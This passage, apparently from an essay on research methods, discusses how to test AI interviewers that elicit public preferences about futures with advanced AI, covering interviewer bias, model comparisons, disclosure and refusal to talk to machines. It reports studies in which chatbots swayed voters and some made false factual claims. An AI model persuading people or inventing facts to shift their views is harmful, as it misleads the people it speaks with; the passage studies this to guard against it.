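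The most informative control would be to bias the interviewer deliberately. Researchers could randomly assign participants to an interviewer that favours world X, one that favours world Y or one with neutral instructions, and tell them afterwards about the manipulation. Suppose half the participants prefer X at first and 62% do after the neutral interview. If 64% prefer X after the interview biased towards X and 60% do after the one biased towards Y, the interviewer's bias has little effect on the result. If those figures are 80% and 40%, a slight unintended bias in the neutral interviewer could explain the whole 12-point rise.

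As in experiments with lessons and linked questions, some people should only read the facts on a page, and others should just answer twice, for comparison. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), which concerns urban planning, recommends giving all citizens the same core information and testing different AI dialogue partners on people before using one in a real consultation. It warns against using simulated citizens for these tests because they may not have the same range of preferences as real ones.

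The facts an interviewer gives participants need checking in advance. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments in which chatbots were much less persuasive when they could not use facts, and in which some of their factual claims were false. An interviewer that answers from a list of facts agreed on by supporters of both worlds would be less likely to invent a claim that decides a participant's preference.

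Researchers should also repeat the interviews with different models, because models can differ in how persuasive they are and how they interview. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Wuttke and colleagues kept using GPT-4o as their interviewer because GPT-5, with the same instructions, went off topic and asked too many follow-up questions.

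Telling people that they are talking to an AI model does little to protect them from its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that an AI label had only a small effect, whereas disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade reduced its influence on all 60 policy issues tested. An AI interviewer with neutral instructions has no such aim to disclose, but it could still tell people that its questions may influence them and show them which considerations it has and hasn't raised.

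Asking people again a month later would reveal only some of the interviewer's influence. In the experiments that Vanguard describes, about half the persuasive effect in Britain and a third in the United States remained after a month. A lasting change in preference may therefore still come from effective persuasion rather than good reasons, so researchers should also ask people to give the best argument for the world they rejected.

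A model's summary of many people's views should be tested separately. Revel and Pénigaud suggest giving a model sets of statements with a known balance of opinion, to see whether its summary gives too much weight to the majority or the minority. They note that language models tend to make texts more alike and that many lean left when they answer political questions. Nobody yet knows how much these tendencies affect summaries of what people wrote.

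### People who don't want to talk to a machine

Revel and Pénigaud hope that private conversations will include people who would be ignored in a group because they lack status or speak less fluently. But some people will refuse to take part because the interviewer is a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) report showing 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, in February 2025. They randomly described each task as the job of either a human or an AI system. When AI did the work, people were less interested in taking part and expected a lower-quality deliberation.

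The difference was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw it as beneficial. This would be a particular problem for a study of futures with advanced AI, because if the people most worried about AI decline the interview, the public will seem more comfortable with such futures than it is.

These respondents were reacting to descriptions, and experience may reassure some of them. The Germans who completed Wuttke and colleagues' interviews rated the interviewer as polite and impartial, and most felt that it captured their views much better than the standard survey did. Yet many said they would prefer an ordinary survey next time, especially those who had to type their answers. The ratings also leave out everyone who gave up, which people were most likely to do when they had to speak aloud.

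Letting people choose between speaking and typing would make an AI interview easier, but wouldn't reduce distrust of the AI. Researchers could offer a human interviewer to anyone who refuses the AI one, and randomly assign some of the willing participants to a human as well. Comparing these participants with the willing ones interviewed by the AI would show whether the kind of interviewer changes the answers. If it doesn't, any difference between the answers of people who accept the AI interviewer and those who refuse it probably reflects a difference in the futures they want.
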